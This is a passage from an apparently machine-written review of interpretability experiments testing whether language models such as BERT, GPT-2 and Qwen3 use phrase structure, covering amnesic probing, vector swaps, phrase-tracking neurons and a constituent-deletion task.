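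Lu and colleagues tested models in three ways on the same 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. They scored each model's answers, applied its output layer to its intermediate hidden states, and trained linear probes on those states. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, answered 79% of the items correctly, and applying its output layer to intermediate states never gave higher accuracy. The best probe got every item right. When the model had to choose the right paraphrase of a "promise"-type sentence, it was correct only 58% of the time.

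The perfect probe score calls for some caution because it is the best result across all layers and several combinations of word vectors. A probe could also succeed by learning which verbs behave like "promise". Lu and colleagues checked this by testing probes on verbs held out of training. For the "promise" type, the 14B model's probe still worked, but the probes on the six smaller models depended heavily on the particular verbs. Only the 14B model, the largest, therefore gives clear evidence of a general relation that its answers do not reflect.

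Their interventions test more directly whether the models use the structure. In instruction-tuned models, copying activations into the network restored the right answer best about ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. This raised accuracy on "promise" questions by 37 points, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no effect. The direction a probe finds can evidently carry the information without affecting the model's answers.

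### Removing phrase boundaries from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is one of the oldest removal experiments and the closest to this subject. It erased several kinds of linguistic information from BERT-base and measured how well the model still predicted words. Two of these kinds concern constituency, namely whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

To erase a property, they train a linear classifier to predict it from the hidden states and then delete the direction that the classifier uses. For a classifier with a single weight vector *w* of length 1, the cleaned vector is

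$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) and the classifier's weights are (0.6, 0.8). The classifier's score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the classifier can no longer distinguish this word from any other. Elazar and colleagues then train a new classifier on the resulting vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

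Deleting any directions does some damage, so the control deletes the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at filling in a masked word when the directions are deleted after the last layer.

| Information erased | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy, nothing deleted | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, information erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
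| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Part of speech | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Erasing phrase boundaries lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about one point, barely more than deleting random directions does. Erasing parts of speech, which a probe reads about as accurately, lowers it by 24 points. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, and so mostly had to copy it, erasing phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 or 94.3. Across the six properties tested with the word visible, how accurately a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.085).

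The row for dependency labels shows how interventions can damage unrelated information. The procedure deleted 820 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which erases everything, and the random control did the same. With the word visible, it deleted 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 12% for deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters for word prediction, but most of that fall would have happened whatever the directions encoded. The phrase-boundary result is much less affected by this problem, because the procedure had to delete only a few dozen directions.

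BERT may still use phrase structure, but have already turned it into expectations about the missing word by the last layer. In "the old dog chased a ___", the vector at the gap would then need to favour nouns, but would no longer need to encode the structure that makes a noun likely. Elazar and colleagues offer a similar explanation and tested it by erasing the phrase information at earlier layers. The loss was greatest at layers 5 and 7 for the starts of phrases and at layer 6 for the ends, close to the layers where Arps and colleagues' probes worked best. Elazar and colleagues note that even there the loss for phrase starts was small.

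A yes-or-no label for the start of a phrase also captures only a small part of constituency, because it doesn't record which phrase contains which or what type each one is. Much of the label can also be predicted from parts of speech, since a determiner usually begins a noun phrase, and this experiment leaves parts of speech in place. Erasing parts of speech reduced accuracy most on the small grammatical words that often stand at the edges of phrases. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. That erasure may well have also removed some of BERT's information about phrases.

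The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes could recover the erased property in later layers, so BERT must have kept some of it in another form. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that BERT's final prediction doesn't depend on an explicit, linearly readable marker of phrase boundaries. It provides much less evidence about whether phrase structure influenced the prediction earlier in the computation.

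### Swapping one verb's vector for another's

Deleting directions from a vector can make it unlike any the network normally produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Swapping in a vector from a real sentence reduces this risk. Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) changed models' behaviour in predictable ways by editing what a probe had identified, though not consistently across models or probes. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Eisape and colleagues (2022), who intervened on GPT-2's internal states as it generated text.

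Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used swaps to test for a kind of constituent, the phase. In Chomsky's minimalist theory of grammar, a sentence is built up in stages, and a phase is a stretch of structure that the grammar completes as a unit. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", is a phase. The clause in "him to eat" lacks its outermost layer. Chen and Chin compared questions of three kinds:

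- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun and the verb after it are one dependency link apart in all three questions, so a structural probe that recovered only dependency distances would put them equally far apart. In all 13 models that Chen and Chin tested, at most layers, the probe put "he" and "ate" in the third question closest together, "him" and "eat" in the first question further apart, and "him" and "eat" in the second question furthest apart. Chen and Chin expected this, because only the third question encloses both words in a complete tensed clause. The differences are small, about 0.1 to 0.3 against a typical distance of 2 to 3.

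The second question also has an extra word, "to", between the pronoun and the verb. To rule out an effect of the wording, they ran the model on one question and replaced its vector for the main verb with the vector from another question. Replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think" leaves the text unchanged, but it should shrink the distance between "him" and "eat" and increase the distance between "what" and "him". The reverse swap should do the opposite.

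All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the directions were independent coin tosses, about one model in 16 would get all four right. The directions aren't fully independent, but 8 of 13 is still far more than chance would explain. Swaps between verbs of the same class, such as "expect" and "want", had no consistent effect. Chen and Chin have no general explanation for why the other five models differ.

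A verb like "think" is nearly always followed by a clause, so its vector may encode which words are likely to come next without encoding a tree. Chen and Chin partly addressed this by using "expect" for both kinds of clause, as in "what did she expect he ate?". The distances still differed in the same direction in every model, but that comparison involved no swap.

These experiments show that the representation of one word affects the representations of others in the way the theory predicts. Chen and Chin didn't measure whether the models' predictions change, and they leave that question open. They tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, but not BERT or GPT-2. Kennedy's two 2025 studies, on which they build, used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to look for structure beyond dependency distance, but the swaps are new to Chen and Chin's work.

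### Neurons that keep time with phrases

In GPT-2 and five later models, *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* found neurons whose activity rises and falls in time with phrases or sentences, which makes them candidate targets for an intervention. The technique comes from brain research and uses four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, such as "old dogs chase cats", so a phrase ends at every second word and a sentence at every fourth.

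Word order alone can produce the same rhythm. If every sentence runs adjective, noun, verb, noun, every second word is a noun, and a neuron that responds to nouns will respond at the phrase rate without representing any phrase. The study therefore shuffled the words within each sentence as a control and counted neurons whose rhythm was much stronger in the original text. This removes rhythms that any ordering of these words would produce, but shuffling destroys the regular positions of the nouns along with the phrases, so the control can't distinguish a neuron that tracks phrases from one that tracks nouns.

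The cutoff also guarantees that some neurons are selected, because it requires only that a neuron's difference from the control be at least two standard deviations above the average, a condition that a few per cent of neurons would meet in most distributions. The locations of these neurons and how they compare across models are more informative, but both results concern selectivity rather than use. Testing whether GPT-2 uses its phrase neurons would require switching them off and checking whether its predictions get worse where phrase structure matters.

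### Deleting words by example

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, used a test that needs no access to a model's internals. They gave people and language models one example of a sentence with some words removed and asked them to treat another sentence the same way. One prompt describes a man who says "she had" instead of "she had an idea", and asks what he would say instead of "we put some orders together". The prompt never mentions phrases or deletion. The words removed in the example always form a complete constituent, but the example also fits many other rules, such as "drop the last two words".

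Deleting a random string of neighbouring words usually does not remove a whole constituent. In "the old dog chased a cat", only 3 of the 14 strings of two to five neighbouring words are constituents. On sentences built to have the same structure in English and Chinese, ChatGPT deleted a whole constituent 87% of the time in English, and bilingual speakers did so 93% of the time. In Chinese, ChatGPT did so only 43% of the time, still above chance, and native speakers did so 97% of the time. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 behaved broadly like ChatGPT on a wider mix of sentences.

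The choice of constituent also depended on the language. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase directly after a verb, and the new sentence has "for the future" after its verb. Deleting "the future" would match the type of phrase, and deleting "for the future" would match its position under the verb. Both people and ChatGPT preferred to match the position in English and leaned towards matching the type in Chinese.

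The words that people and models delete depend on the example, so their deletions can be combined into a tree. Suppose that for "John found the cat", 53% of the answers delete "the cat", 44% delete "found the cat" and 3% delete "John found". The tree (John (found (the cat))) contains the strings deleted in 97% of the answers, while ((John found) (the cat)) contains those deleted in only 56%. Liu, Xiang and Ding found the best tree for each of 60 sentences in each language, using the same kind of chart parser as Kim, Li and Lee. These trees explained about 80% of ChatGPT's deletions and matched the treebank's trees better than trees built from random deletions did.

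### Whether word statistics could explain the deletions

The first control was a small LSTM that received word vectors and positions but had no experience of language beyond the task. After one example it chose constituents about as often as chance, and it needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT on the simplest version of the task. In the *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee called this baseline uninformative and another suggested GPT-2. The supplement to the published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), accordingly reports a GPT-2 with no pre-training, which needed about 100 examples to reach ChatGPT's rate. This is the only GPT-2 in the study, and it shows what the architecture learns without prior knowledge of language. The control shows that the task is not trivial, but a network without pre-training also lacks the other knowledge that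 pre-training gives, such as which words tend to occur together.

Some results point to word statistics. When a verb and preposition form a common combination, such as "look at", people and ChatGPT tended to keep the preposition and delete only the noun phrase after it. This tendency increased with the strength of the combination, with a correlation of 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were also more grammatical than people's and preserved more of the original meaning. Leaving out an optional phrase usually keeps a sentence grammatical, so a model that has only learned to produce acceptable sentences would delete constituents fairly often without representing a tree.

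Other results are harder to explain this way. ChatGPT still favoured constituents in meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", where familiar word combinations should help much less. A classifier was also used to distinguish the strings ChatGPT had deleted from random strings. Whether a string was a constituent was a better predictor than its length or its dependency links, except that in Chinese the tree-based measures did about equally well. The supplement suggests that ChatGPT may have favoured constituents partly because the examples it was given always deleted them, and one referee asked what people would do after an example that deleted a nonconstituent.

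The structure could also come from memorised annotation. The test sentences came largely from the PTB and its Chinese counterpart, and a referee pointed out that ChatGPT can write PTB-style brackets when asked. In the supplement, trees rebuilt from ChatGPT's deletions explained those deletions better than the trees it wrote on request, and sentences it parsed accurately in one way were not reliably parsed accurately in the other. If ChatGPT were recalling annotations in both tasks, the two sets of trees should agree more closely.

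A referee also objected that the task is a language puzzle rather than ordinary language use, so people could solve it with grammar they learned at school. The same doubt applies to ChatGPT, whose answers varied more with the wording of the prompt than people's did. When the prompt attributed the odd speech to a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um".

The deletion task can't easily show whether BERT and the original GPT-2 use the structure that parsers read out, because BERT doesn't generate continuations and GPT-2 is probably too small to learn an unfamiliar rule from one example. A stronger test for these models would swap or remove a constituent's representation at the middle layers, where the readouts work best, and measure the effect on the models' word predictions.
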